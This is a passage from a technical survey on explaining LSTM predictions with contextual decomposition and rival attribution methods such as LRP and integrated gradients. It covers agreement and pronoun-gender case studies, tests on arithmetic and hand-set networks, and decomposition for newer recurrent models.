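The shares also change when the same constant is added to every output intercept, even though this leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. Adding 10, for example, raises the two logits from 8 and 6 to 18 and 16. The shares of "boys" then become 22% and 21%, which reverses their order.

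The difference between the two contributions avoids this problem because it is 0.7 both before and after the change. Adding the same vector to every word's output weights also leaves both the probabilities and this difference unchanged. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes a wider family of such explanations for why a model predicted one word instead of another. A middle option is to print both sets of contributions without dividing by the logits, as *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) does for "approve" and "approves".

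### Singular as the default

Jumelet and colleagues averaged the matrices over many sentences with a prepositional phrase. When the subject was plural, it contributed most to the plural verb. When the subject was singular, it contributed positively to the singular verb, but less than the initial states did, and the determiner also contributed a lot. The intervening noun contributed to the incorrect verb, which matched it in number. Support for plural verbs therefore came mainly from plural nouns, but singular verbs also received support from parts of the input that have no number.

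The researchers then scored the two verb forms using only one part of the decomposition and counted how often the correct form had the higher score. They call this pruning. They reasoned that if the network chooses the verb because of the subject, removing everything else should raise accuracy by eliminating distractions. The table shows accuracy with the output intercept added back to each score.

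| Sentence | Full model | Subject (IN) | INTERCEPT* | Subject (¬INTERCEPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| the boys greet | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 100% |
| the boy near the car greets (SS) | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| the boy near the cars greets (SP) | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| the boys near the car greet (PS) | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
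| the boys near the cars greet (PP) | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |
| the boy near Pat greets | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 98.3% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

When the subject is plural, its contribution alone is at least as accurate as the full model, and the gain is largest when a singular name such as "Pat" comes between the subject and the verb. When the subject is singular, its contribution alone is less accurate than the full model in three of the four kinds of sentence. The contribution of the intercepts and initial states almost always favours the singular when there are words between the subject and the verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network uses default reasoning, predicting the singular unless there is enough evidence for the plural.

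The intercept column, however, reflects the subject as well as a default preference. In the shortest sentences, it favours the singular 97.3% of the time after "the boy" but only 67.3% of the time after "the boys". These rates would be equal if the column reflected only constants, so the gates must carry some information about the subject into this score.

The output intercept complicates the picture further, because it is higher on average for plural verbs. The pruned scores include all of it but leave out most of the singular preference that normally balances it. Hupkes reports accuracy with and without the output intercept:

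| Condition | Full model, with | Full model, without | Subject (IN), with | Subject (IN), without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 99.2% | 99.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| SP | 87.2% | 94.3% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| PS | 92.0% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PP | 99.0% | 94.8% | 100% | 99.3% |

Without the output intercept, a singular subject predicts the verb's number almost as well as a plural one. The drop from 99.2% to 93.0% in these sentences therefore comes from the intercept, a constant that favours the plural, rather than from a lack of information in singular subjects. The intercept does not explain every drop, however. In "the boy greets", the subject's contribution alone gives only 91.3% accuracy even without the intercept, while the full model makes no errors.

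The evidence for a singular preference in the rest of the network is stronger. Removing the output intercept lowers the full model's accuracy in PS by 9 points and raises it in SP by 7 points, as one would expect if the hidden state favoured the singular. Hupkes suggests that the two preferences may compensate for each other.

### Why the default is the rarer verb form

The default is singular, even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular forms. English uses "greet" after plural nouns, but also as the infinitive and after "I", "you" and "we". Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that a network would prefer the plural for this reason when its prediction is uncertain, and that this could explain why SP is harder than PS. Without the output intercept, SP becomes the easier condition (94.3% against 83.0%). This supports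 part of their explanation, since it shows that the extra difficulty of SP in this network depends on the output intercept.

The two opposite preferences may reflect two kinds of frequency. The output intercept is the same in every context, so it can capture only how common a word is overall. The hidden state depends on the context, and an infinitive is unlikely after "the boy near the car", so the relevant frequency there is how often subjects are singular. In the Wikipedia corpus that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used for *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), 68% of subjects were singular. The GCD experiments do not test this explanation, but retraining the network on text in which these frequencies differ would. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) proposes such an experiment for a related asymmetry,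 in which both people and recurrent networks make more errors when a plural noun follows a singular subject than when a singular noun follows a plural subject.

Other language models do not consistently default to the singular. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) tested recurrent networks on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb. One network often chose a singular main verb even when the subjects of both clauses were plural, but for the verb inside the relative clause it made most errors when both subjects were singular. The models in *Language acquisition* (2023) favoured plural verbs early in training, and on the harder tests this preference persisted. Both studies measured only the models' outputs, so they cannot separate the effect of the output intercept from that of the rest of the network.

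### "He" and "she"

Unlike agreement, pronoun prediction often has no single correct answer. After "the father likes the woman, because", both "he" and "she" are acceptable, so the model's choice does not show whether it has linked the pronoun to the right person. Jumelet and colleagues used GCD to examine which noun each pronoun's logit comes from.

Two sets of sentences use templates from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias. One set contains nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other contains job titles with a stereotyped gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each set has 500 sentences for every combination of a masculine (M) or feminine (F) subject and object.

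The first measure was the noun's share of the logit of "he" minus its share of the logit of "she". By this measure, masculine nouns favoured "he" and feminine nouns favoured "she", and the effect was stronger for feminine nouns. But the measure compares shares of two different logits, so adding an arbitrary constant to all logits would change the strength of both effects and possibly their direction.

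The pruning results compare the scores for "he" and "she" directly, so they do not have this problem. The table shows how often "he" scored higher, again with the output intercept included.

| Nouns | Condition | Full model | Subject | Object | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite gender | MM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Definite gender | MF | 58.6% | 100% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Definite gender | FM | 37.0% | 29.2% | 100% | 100% |
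| Definite gender | FF | 1.2% | 77.2% | 88.8% | 100% |
| Stereotyped | MM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stereotyped | MF | 94.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Stereotyped | FM | 88.8% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Stereotyped | FF | 84.6% | 92.8% | 97.4% | 100% |

When both nouns are definitely masculine or both definitely feminine, the full model almost always predicts a pronoun of that gender. When they differ, it slightly prefers the gender of the subject, which is further from the pronoun. With job titles, it prefers "he" in every condition, even when both jobs are stereotypically female.

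In the FF row for nouns of definite gender, the full model chose "he" in only 1.2% of sentences, although the subject's part favoured "he" in 77.2% and the object's part in 88.8%. The output intercept again causes this discrepancy. It is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference of 1.66 that would make "he" about 5.3 times as probable if everything else were equal. A single feminine noun often cannot outweigh this difference, but the whole sentence can. Without the intercept, the subject's part favours "he" in 0.8% of these sentences and the object's part in 1.2%.

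With job titles, removing the output intercept makes much less difference. Two stereotypically female jobs still favour "he", in 75.6% of sentences for the subject and 84.0% for the object. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats stereotypically male jobs as male but does not treat stereotypically female jobs as female. The claim about female jobs is well supported. The claim about male jobs would need a comparison with neutral nouns such as "person", because the other words in these sentences also slightly favour "he", and "doctor" may just leave that masculine default in place. The stereotypes have some effect, since the full model chooses "he" less often after two female jobs (84.6%) than after two male ones (100%).

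These scores also may not show that the model identifies whom a pronoun refers to. A network that only made "she" more likely after any feminine noun would give much the same results. Sentences in which grammar or meaning rules out one of the two people would distinguish between these possibilities.

The masculine default matches the training text, where "he" is nearly four times as frequent as "she", but the singular default does not, since singular verb forms are less frequent than plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues therefore think that the default does not follow directly from frequency and probably depends on the phenomenon.

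The pruning results cast doubt on Hupkes's suggestion that the masculine preference, which she locates in the output intercepts, might be easy to correct there. Even without the output intercept, INTERCEPT* favours "he" in 92% to 98% of the sentences with nouns of definite gender, so lowering that one constant would leave a second source of the preference in place. The embeddings can also matter. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed an LSTM throughout its training on Wikipedia and found that its input embeddings represent female and male gender asymmetrically. Correcting those embeddings reduced the bias in a separate task, judging how similar two sentences are in meaning.

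### How much depends on the order of the intercepts

Jumelet and colleagues published their results both with the intercept first and with an average over all orders. In the forget-gate example, this choice changed the original inside part by only about 0.01, but its effect on the final scores can be very large:

| Sentence and set | Intercept first | All orders |
|---|---|---|
| the boy greets, IN | 100% | 73.3% |
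| the boy greets, ¬INTERCEPT | 7.7% | 69.7% |
| the boys greet, ¬INTERCEPT | 65.7% | 100% |
| SP, ¬INTERCEPT | 14.3% | 60.5% |
| PS, ¬INTERCEPT | 82.7% | 100% |
| the boys greet, INTERCEPT* | 7.3% | 32.7% |

The researchers' main conclusions hold under both methods. Leaving out the intercepts hurts performance more on singular subjects than on plural ones, and the intercepts alone favour the singular. In the pronoun sentences, averaging over all orders slightly strengthens the masculine preference.

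The absolute numbers, however, support very different descriptions of the network. A score of 7.7% would mean that a singular subject, without the intercepts, nearly always favors the wrong verb, while 69.7% would mean that it usually favors the right one. The IN scores for "the boy greets" change in the opposite direction, from 100% to 73.3%. With the intercept first, one would not have concluded that the subject is insufficient in the simplest sentences. One likely reason is that IN includes the product of the two intercepts at the subject. Putting the intercepts first enlarges that product, so the subject's score includes more of the singular default.

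Averaging over all orders is easier to defend because it treats equal inputs equally. But agreement between the two methods addresses only one of the choices that determine the scores. Hupkes acknowledges that it is unclear how much the approximation affects the results, and that the best set of interactions for a question is not always obvious.

### Pruned scores and real interventions

Pruning does not change the network, although Jumelet and colleagues describe its results as evidence of a causal relation between plural subjects and plural verbs, and Hupkes calls the procedure information ablation. The LSTM reads the whole sentence and computes all its gates as usual. The researcher then takes one part of the final state and calculates what the output layer would produce from it. The 100% accuracy in PS therefore describes the decomposition, and does not show that the network would make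 no errors if it received only the subject's information.

The forget-gate example shows that a pruned score can have the opposite sign from the result of an intervention. ¬INTERCEPT leaves out the intercept's share of 0.731, so the remaining shares add up to -0.231 and turn the phrase's 0.8 into -0.185. A real gate is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of stored content. If the intercept were set to 0, the gate would be $\sigma(1 - 2) = 0.269$ and the cell would keep 0.215 of the phrase's 0.8.

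Lu and colleagues intervened on the same network. When they left only the subject's candidates unfrozen, the network chose the right verb in 70% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase. The subject's GCD score favored the right verb in about 96%, averaged over the four conditions. Much of the difference is probably because GCD keeps the gate values from the real sentence.

The network seems to default to the singular but still use the number of a singular subject. Both the ablations and the influence paths indicate that it uses unit 988 when the subject is singular. If it predicted singular verbs only because it detected no plural, it would not need to store singular subjects.

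The strongest interventional evidence for a default comes from the 20 Italian LSTMs, which fell back on the singular after Lakretz and colleagues removed several number units. In the same experiment on gender agreement between nouns and adjectives, removing three units left average accuracy close to chance for both masculine (56%) and feminine (52%) subjects, and removing more did not push it below chance for either gender. These models therefore have a default for number but apparently none for gender. This does not contradict the English pronoun results, since choosing between "he" and "she" is a different task from matching an adjective to its noun, but it does not support a general masculine default.

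A simple test of whether the English LSTM has a singular default would use subjects that do not reveal their number, as in "the sheep near the". If it has one, the hidden state should contribute more to the logits of singular verbs than to those of plural verbs, before the output intercept shifts the choice towards the plural. Comparing the two logits with and without the intercept would test this on the network's actual output, without dividing any gate.

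## Testing the explanations where the answer is known

The inside and outside parts of contextual decomposition (CD) always add up to the whole prediction, even if the method divides it wrongly. Researchers therefore test the division on tasks where they know in advance what each input should contribute, such as subtracting one number from another. CD is nearly perfect on some of these tasks and fails on others, and a method's accuracy depends heavily on how it treats gates.

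### The rival methods

Most tests compare CD with occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If $f(x)$ is the score to explain and $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, the first three methods give the word these scores:

$$\text{occlusion: } f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

$$\text{gradient times input: } x_t \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}(x)$$

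$$\text{integrated gradients: } x_t \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

Gradient times input gives a word a score near zero if an activation function is flat at the actual text. Integrated gradients reduces this problem, since $\alpha$ scales all the embeddings from zero to their actual values.

LRP starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit $j$ passes the relevance $R_j$ it has received to the units below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its input $z_j$:

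$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged. Scoring every word takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas CD and occlusion need a separate run for each word.

In an LSTM, LRP also needs a rule for products of a gate and content. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already determined how much content gets through, so the content's relevance reflects the gate's value. If a cell keeps 0.5 from its old content and adds 0.45, the old content receives 0.5/0.95, or 53%, of the cell's relevance, whichever words opened or closed the gates. The treatment of gates in generalised contextual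 decomposition comes from this rule.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical argument for the rule. A sigmoid gate is never exactly 0, so the product of gate and content can be zero only if the content is zero. From the nearest point where this happens, changing the content alone is enough to reach the actual product. The argument is exact only if the content does not pass through a tanh, but in a standard LSTM it does.

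### Adding and subtracting two numbers

To test the methods on a task with a known answer, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single unit to add or subtract two numbers. The network reads a sequence of up to 14 pairs, each containing one number and a zero. The two numbers it should use are in the first position of their pairs, and the numbers it should ignore are in the second. For subtraction, the network subtracts the later number from the earlier one. The researchers trained 50 accurate networks for each task, each with 17 adjustable weights.

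A correct explanation gives each of the two numbers a score proportional to its value, negative for the number the network subtracts, and gives all other numbers a score of zero. The table shows the correlation between scores and values. The last column shows the share of the total score, ignoring signs, assigned to the two relevant numbers in the subtraction task.

| Method | Addition, first | Addition, second | Subtraction, first | Subtraction, second | Share on the right numbers |
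|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | -100% | 100% |
| LRP, nothing to gates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | -99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% | -98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | -69.0% | 25.4% |
| CD | 100.0% | 100.0% | -25.9% | -50.0% | 49.4% |
| LRP, half to gates | 29.0% | 51.5% | 7.7% | -28.9% | 42.3% |

Contextual decomposition (CD) is almost perfect on addition, but on subtraction it gives half the total score to numbers that do not matter. On average, it gives the first number a lower score when that number is larger. Its results vary widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points for the two correlations, so it may work well for some of them.

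CD also gets the size of the scores wrong. The two relevant scores should add up to the network's output, but CD's mean squared difference is about 0.05. Giving both numbers a score of zero would produce a slightly smaller difference, about 0.042, because the outputs are small and average zero. For LRP, the difference is 0.0008.

Arras and colleagues suggest that CD fails because the gates are saturated (close to 0 or 1), which makes CD's division of the activation functions inaccurate. They suggest that occlusion fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so removing one creates an input unlike any in the training data.

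The contrast with addition fits their explanation of CD. A network can add with gates that never change, so CD has little to divide. To subtract, it has to treat the second number differently from the first, so stored information must change how it processes later input. If that information moves a gate from nearly closed to nearly open, CD divides the change by averaging over input combinations that never occur. Content that the network has erased can then keep a large score, as in the earlier example of a closed forget gate.

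The researchers did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to run GCD on the same 50 networks. GCD applies the whole forget gate to the phrase's stored content, so it should do much better if dividing that gate causes most of the errors. The published result covers only the original rules.

The expected scores are also debatable. The first number contributes its own value, but it also causes the network to subtract the second, and the expected scores don't include this effect. A method that includes it would produce different scores without necessarily being wrong. However, this cannot explain why half of CD's total score goes to irrelevant numbers.

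A bad result can also mean that the test is faulty. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks for this with pairs of sentences that differ by one sentiment word. Removing a positive word should lower the model's preference for the positive label, so a working test must detect the drop. The arithmetic task passes a similar check, since LRP and gradient times input are nearly perfect on the same networks where CD fails.

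### Deleting words from reviews

CD did much better when Arras and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews. They used an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and assigns it one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. For sentences it classified correctly, they removed up to three words, starting with those a method scored as most important for the correct class. A faster fall in accuracy means that the method has better identified the words the network relies on.

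They repeated the test on misclassified sentences, this time deleting the words with the lowest scores first, which should raise accuracy. The results are scaled so that 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of choosing the words by occlusion scores computed from the class probabilities.

| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, nothing to gates | 97 | 49 |
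| Occlusion, score before softmax | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, half to gates | -3 | 3 |

The difference between 92 and 97 is small compared with the reported standard deviations of up to 16 points. CD is further behind LRP at finding words that count against the correct class, where the standard deviations are below 5.

These results are compatible with CD's failure at subtraction because the deletion test only requires a method to put the most influential words in roughly the right order. A method can get every score wrong by a factor of two and still do well. Much of a review's sentiment also comes from adding up positive and negative words, and CD handles addition well. Finally, a score in the sentiment network combines the contributions of many units, so errors in some units may partly cancel out, which cannot happen in a network with one unit.

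The deletion test also favours occlusion, because the two measure almost the same thing. Occlusion sets the top of the deletion scale even though it fails at subtraction. Gradient times input passes the subtraction test but reaches only 66 on the deletion test. A method's individual scores can therefore still be wrong when it agrees with the deletion test.

Another weakness is that deleting words creates ungrammatical sentences, to which the network may respond in unusual ways. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) raise this objection in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They also discuss an earlier deletion test by Marco Ancona and colleagues, in which LRP did worse than occlusion and gradient times input on a sentiment LSTM. Ancona's test treated the gates differently, so it does not contradict the good results for the LRP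 rule that assigns them no relevance.

Arras and colleagues changed one line of the contextual decomposition (CD) code that Murdoch and colleagues had released, so that a phrase no longer included the word at its end index. This improved CD's results in all their experiments, but CD still fails at subtraction.

### Pointing to the subject of a verb

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that leave sentences intact. In the first, an LSTM reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The LSTM is a classifier trained on this task, not a language model. If its prediction is correct, the word with the highest score should be the subject. If the prediction is wrong, the highest-scoring word should at least be a noun with the number the LSTM predicted.

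For the second test, the researchers mixed sentences from different documents and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. When a network assigns a hybrid document to a topic, the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence on that topic. One version uses posts from 20 newsgroups, and the other uses positive and negative Yelp reviews.

| Method | Subject | Noun with the wrongly predicted number | Newsgroups | Yelp |
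|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 86% | 57% | 77% | 92% |
| LRP, nothing to gates | 86% | 52% | 79% | 91% |
| Occlusion | 86% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | 46% | 60% | 85% |
| Gradient times input | 73% | 46% | 59% | 81% |
| LIMSSE | 67% | 55% | 83% | 93% |
| Last word before the verb | 66% | 25% | – | – |
| Random word | 27% | 12% | 22% | 70% |

The method that Poerner and colleagues call "decomposition" is the cell decomposition that Murdoch and Szlam published in 2017, which follows content only along the cell state. The comparison did not include CD. Cell decomposition did as well as LRP on LSTMs, but the researchers advise against it because it misses information that travels by other routes and gave inconsistent results on other architectures. They recommend LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that explains the difference between the actual output and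 the output for a neutral input.

LIMSSE, the researchers' own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random snippets of up to six words. It was the best of these methods on hybrid documents. However, it was hardly better at finding subjects than choosing the last word before the verb, because a snippet may not contain both the subject and the words that separate it from the verb. A method that is good at finding topic words can therefore still be poor at explaining agreement over a distance.

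The baselines show that parts of these tests are easy. In two thirds of the sentences, the subject is the last word before the verb. With only two classes of review, a random word comes from a suitable sentence 70% of the time. The newsgroup test is harder, and gradient times input scores 20 points lower than LRP on it.

Words other than the subject may also be correct answers. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb should be plural. In the shared English language model, GCD traced much of the support for singular verbs to the initial states and the determiner. If a network works this way, a faithful method may give its highest score to a word other than the subject, and the test will count this as an error.

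### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Researchers may know the right answer to a task but not how a trained network finds it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoids this uncertainty by setting all the weights by hand. The study tests occlusion, saliency (the slope alone), gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP on four such networks. Every method gives misleading scores for at least one network.

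The simplest network determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its one unit adds 0.462 for each "a" and subtracts 0.462 for each "b", so the two letters should get scores of about the same size with opposite signs. Gradient times input and integrated gradients produce such scores. Saliency always gives zero. LRP gives zero whenever the numbers of a's and b's are equal, because it distributes the output among the letters and the output is then about zero.

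This failure of LRP depends on how saturated the gates are. Hao tested different gate values on 1,000 strings, each with a prefix containing equal numbers of a's and b's. With gates at 0.982, LRP gave all-zero explanations for 0.2% of these prefixes, but the network's accuracy was only 90.1%. With gates above 0.999, accuracy was 100%, and the share of all-zero explanations rose from 22% to almost 100% as the gates approached 1.

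Two of the other networks use different methods to determine whether a string contains "a" followed later by "b", or one of three similar pairs. One uses seven counters. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each letter. Both classify every string correctly, but their explanation scores are very different. Integrated gradients usually highlights the letters that form a pair for the counter network, but gives erratic scores for the automaton. For the automaton, gradient times input and LRP highlight only the last letter.

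Hao measured the difference with a deletion test, which is fairer here than on English because any string of letters is a valid input. The test repeatedly removes the highest-scoring letter until no pair is left. The best possible choice of letters removes 42.7% of the string on average. Integrated gradients removed 47.5% for the counter network but 94.9% for the automaton, about as much as random deletion (96.1%). Only occlusion did clearly better than random on the automaton, at 52.6%.

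The fourth network reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It stores the open brackets in a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The gradient methods give only zeros because the activation functions are fully saturated. LRP finds the matching bracket when there is one, but often also gives smaller scores to other open brackets.

### CD on the counting network

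Hao left CD to future work, but the counting network is small enough that CD can be applied by hand. The scores in this part come from such a calculation, not from Hao's study.

The gates are practically 1, and their only input is an intercept. After "aaab", the cell holds 0.462 + 0.462 + 0.462 - 0.462 = 0.924, and the output is $\tanh(0.924) = 0.728$. If one "a" is in focus, the cell's inside part is 0.462 and its outside part is also 0.462, so each gets half of the output, 0.364. If "b" is in focus, the inside part is -0.462 and the outside part is 1.386, and the rule for tanh gives

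$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(-0.462) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(0.924) - \tanh(1.386)\big] = -0.293$$

The other methods give the following scores for the same string. The exact Shapley values average over all possible orders of adding the four letters.

| Method | Each "a" | "b" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.364 | -0.293 | 0.799 |
| LRP | 0.364 | -0.364 | 0.728 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.364 | -0.364 | 0.728 |
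| Exact Shapley values | 0.352 | -0.329 | 0.728 |
| Occlusion | 0.296 | -0.154 | 0.734 |
| Gradient times input | 0.185 | -0.185 | 0.370 |

CD gets the signs right, but the score for "b" is about a fifth smaller in magnitude than the score for an "a", and the four scores add up to 0.799 instead of the output of 0.728. CD scores each letter in a separate run, merging the other three letters into one outside part. The inside and outside parts add up to the output in each run (0.364 + 0.364 for an "a" and -0.293 + 1.021 for "b"), but the four inside parts come from different runs, so their sum need not equal the output.

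The smaller score for "b" may be correct. Because tanh flattens as its input grows, removing "b" raises the output only from 0.728 to 0.882, while removing an "a" lowers it from 0.728 to 0.432. The exact Shapley values also give "b" a smaller score, though the difference is smaller. Equal scores are right for the letters' effects on the cell, but less clearly right for their effects on the output.

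When the numbers are equal, CD does better than LRP. For "ab", CD gives the two letters 0.432 and -0.432, which shows that their opposite contributions cancel out, whereas LRP gives both letters zero.

These good results depend on where one puts the sigmoid's constant of 0.5. The calculation above assigns it to the intercept, which then accounts for the entire gate. If the constant goes to the outside part instead, the original rule credits a letter with only half of its contribution and halves that credit again at every later step. The three a's score 0.021, 0.043 and 0.087, and "b" scores -0.159. The sum is slightly negative even though there are more a's than b's, and the scores depend on a letter's position even though position doesn't affect the network's output. Both versions pass the check that the inside and outside parts add up to the output, but only the first describes this network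 well.

GCD avoids the problem because it applies the entire forget and input gates to a letter's content. If the output gate is also applied whole, GCD gives 0.364 and -0.293 regardless of where the constant is assigned.

### When information passes through a gate

The automaton network shows how a method can fail if it assigns no relevance to gates. The network's forget gate erases the cell after every letter, so earlier letters can affect the result only through the input gate, which determines which state the network writes next. LRP assigns no relevance to that gate, so the letters before the last one receive none.

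GCD has the same limitation. For "ab", applying its rule by hand gives the whole output to "b" and nothing to "a". With the intercept first, the original CD rule gives zero to each letter but the whole output to the phrase "ab", which is reasonable because the network accepts the string only when both letters are there. The original rule therefore has an advantage over LRP on networks like this one, but only if one scores phrases as well as single letters.

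The same problem can occur when explaining a trained network. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM on a game in which coins count only if an agent collects them after finding a moneybag. The network had to predict the total reward from the sequence of events. It stored whether the agent had found the moneybag and used this to open the input gate for a coin counter. LRP assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. Versions of LRP that pass some relevance through the gate did detect the moneybag, although a small part of the relevance stayed in the network and didn't reach the inputs.

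No treatment of gates works in every case. Giving half the relevance to the gate helps with the moneybag but fails even when a standard LSTM only has to add two numbers. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses this equal split for multiplicative gates in a newer recurrent architecture. Even the rule that gives gates no relevance became less accurate on arithmetic when Arras and colleagues added more units to the LSTM, which may mean that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates.

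Number agreement involves both kinds of information. The plural of "boys" is content that the network stores in a cell, so LRP and GCD should be able to trace it to the verb. Syntax unit 1150 instead acts on the gates of the number units. A method that assigns no credit to gates can show that the plural came from "boys", but not which words kept the singular "car" from replacing it.

### How realistic are the hand-built networks?

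Hao's counting network resembles what LSTMs learn. The paper cites work by Gail Weiss and colleagues showing that trained LSTMs use cells as counters when the task requires counting. The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in a language model behaves much like a counter.

The automaton network is less realistic. It clears its whole cell state after every letter, whereas Karpathy and colleagues found no forget gate that was consistently closed. Its gates are also far closer to 0 and 1 than training is likely to make them. An input of 50 puts a gate within about $10^{-22}$ of 1. The failure rates in these networks do not predict how often the methods fail on ordinary text, because small differences near 1 decide whether LRP returns anything for the balanced strings.

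The hand-built networks are still useful as counterexamples. They prove that a method can fail on an LSTM that solves its task perfectly, and they let us trace why. The moneybag network suggests that at least one cause of failure, information passing through a gate, also occurs in trained networks.

### Knowing the task is not the same as knowing the model

In tests with trained networks, the known answer usually describes the task, and researchers have to assume that the network uses the same evidence. Poerner and colleagues give an example of how this assumption can fail. In the newsgroup data, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. People who marked the relevant words in one such post ignored the name, but a network can use it to predict the topic, so a method that highlights the name may be right about the network even though it disagrees with the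 people.

Researchers can make the assumption safer by designing the data. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its location, so others don't have to write such tests from scratch. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds to test explanations of image classifiers. It points out that researchers cannot simply treat the object in an ordinary photograph as the correct answer, because the model may also use the background. Even with artificial data, the paper only assumes that the model uses the shapes. The arithmetic networks need a weaker assumption, because the irrelevant numbers are random and a network that relied on them would give wrong outputs.

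Tests on agreement have also become more careful. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses natural sentences with marked subjects and explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. It measures, for example, the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the subject, which uses more of the explanation than the highest score alone. But a faithful method would still score poorly on a model that defaults to the singular.

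Subject-verb agreement may also be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the attention heads and MLPs that matter to a transformer's behaviour. On sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, integrated gradients scores 1.25, a transformer version of LRP 1.23 and gradient times input 1.21, where higher is better. On addition, integrated gradients scores 1.20 and LRP 1.19, but gradient times input scores 0.14. As with the small LSTMs, a weakness shows up on arithmetic but not on another task, though here the method that fails is gradient times input, which passed both arithmetic tests on the LSTMs.

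## Applying decomposition to transformers and newer recurrent models

An LSTM is hard to decompose because its hidden state feeds back into its own gates and candidate. In "not good", for example, the update at "good" already depends on "not". Mamba and similar models drop this feedback, which lets them train on all positions of a text in parallel. Dropping it also means that a layer's state splits into one contribution per position, with no need to divide an activation function.

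### A state that is an exact sum

Suppose a unit's state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

where the factors $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the current input $x_t$. They do the work of the forget gate and the input gate. If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives

$$h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3$$

and in general

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k\Big)\, b_j x_j$$

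The table works through three words with invented numbers.

| Word | $x$ | $a$ | $b$ | Written, $bx$ | Share of $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 1.0 | – | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684 |
| near | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Pat | -0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | -0.06 | -0.060 |

The state goes from 0.8 to 0.82 to 0.719, and the three shares add up to 0.719. The shares follow the cell decomposition formula, but the term for "Pat" cannot contain information about "boys" here, whereas it could in an LSTM. Generalised contextual decomposition would give the same shares, because it applies whole gates to content and this recurrence has no tanh or intercept to divide.

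The shares still leave out the effect of the gates. For example, a unit can count the current run of 1s in a binary string with the update $h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t$. After 1, 1, 1 the state is 3, and each symbol has a share of 1. After 1, 0, 1 the state is 1, all of it assigned to the last symbol. The 0 has a share of zero, even though replacing it with a 1 would raise the state from 1 to 3.

Depth causes a second problem, because in the next layer up, $x_j$ is the lower layer's output at position $j$, which already combines information from several words. There are also non-linear functions between the layers, so the sum is exact for one recurrence but not for a whole model.

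### How much of an LSTM is a weighted sum?

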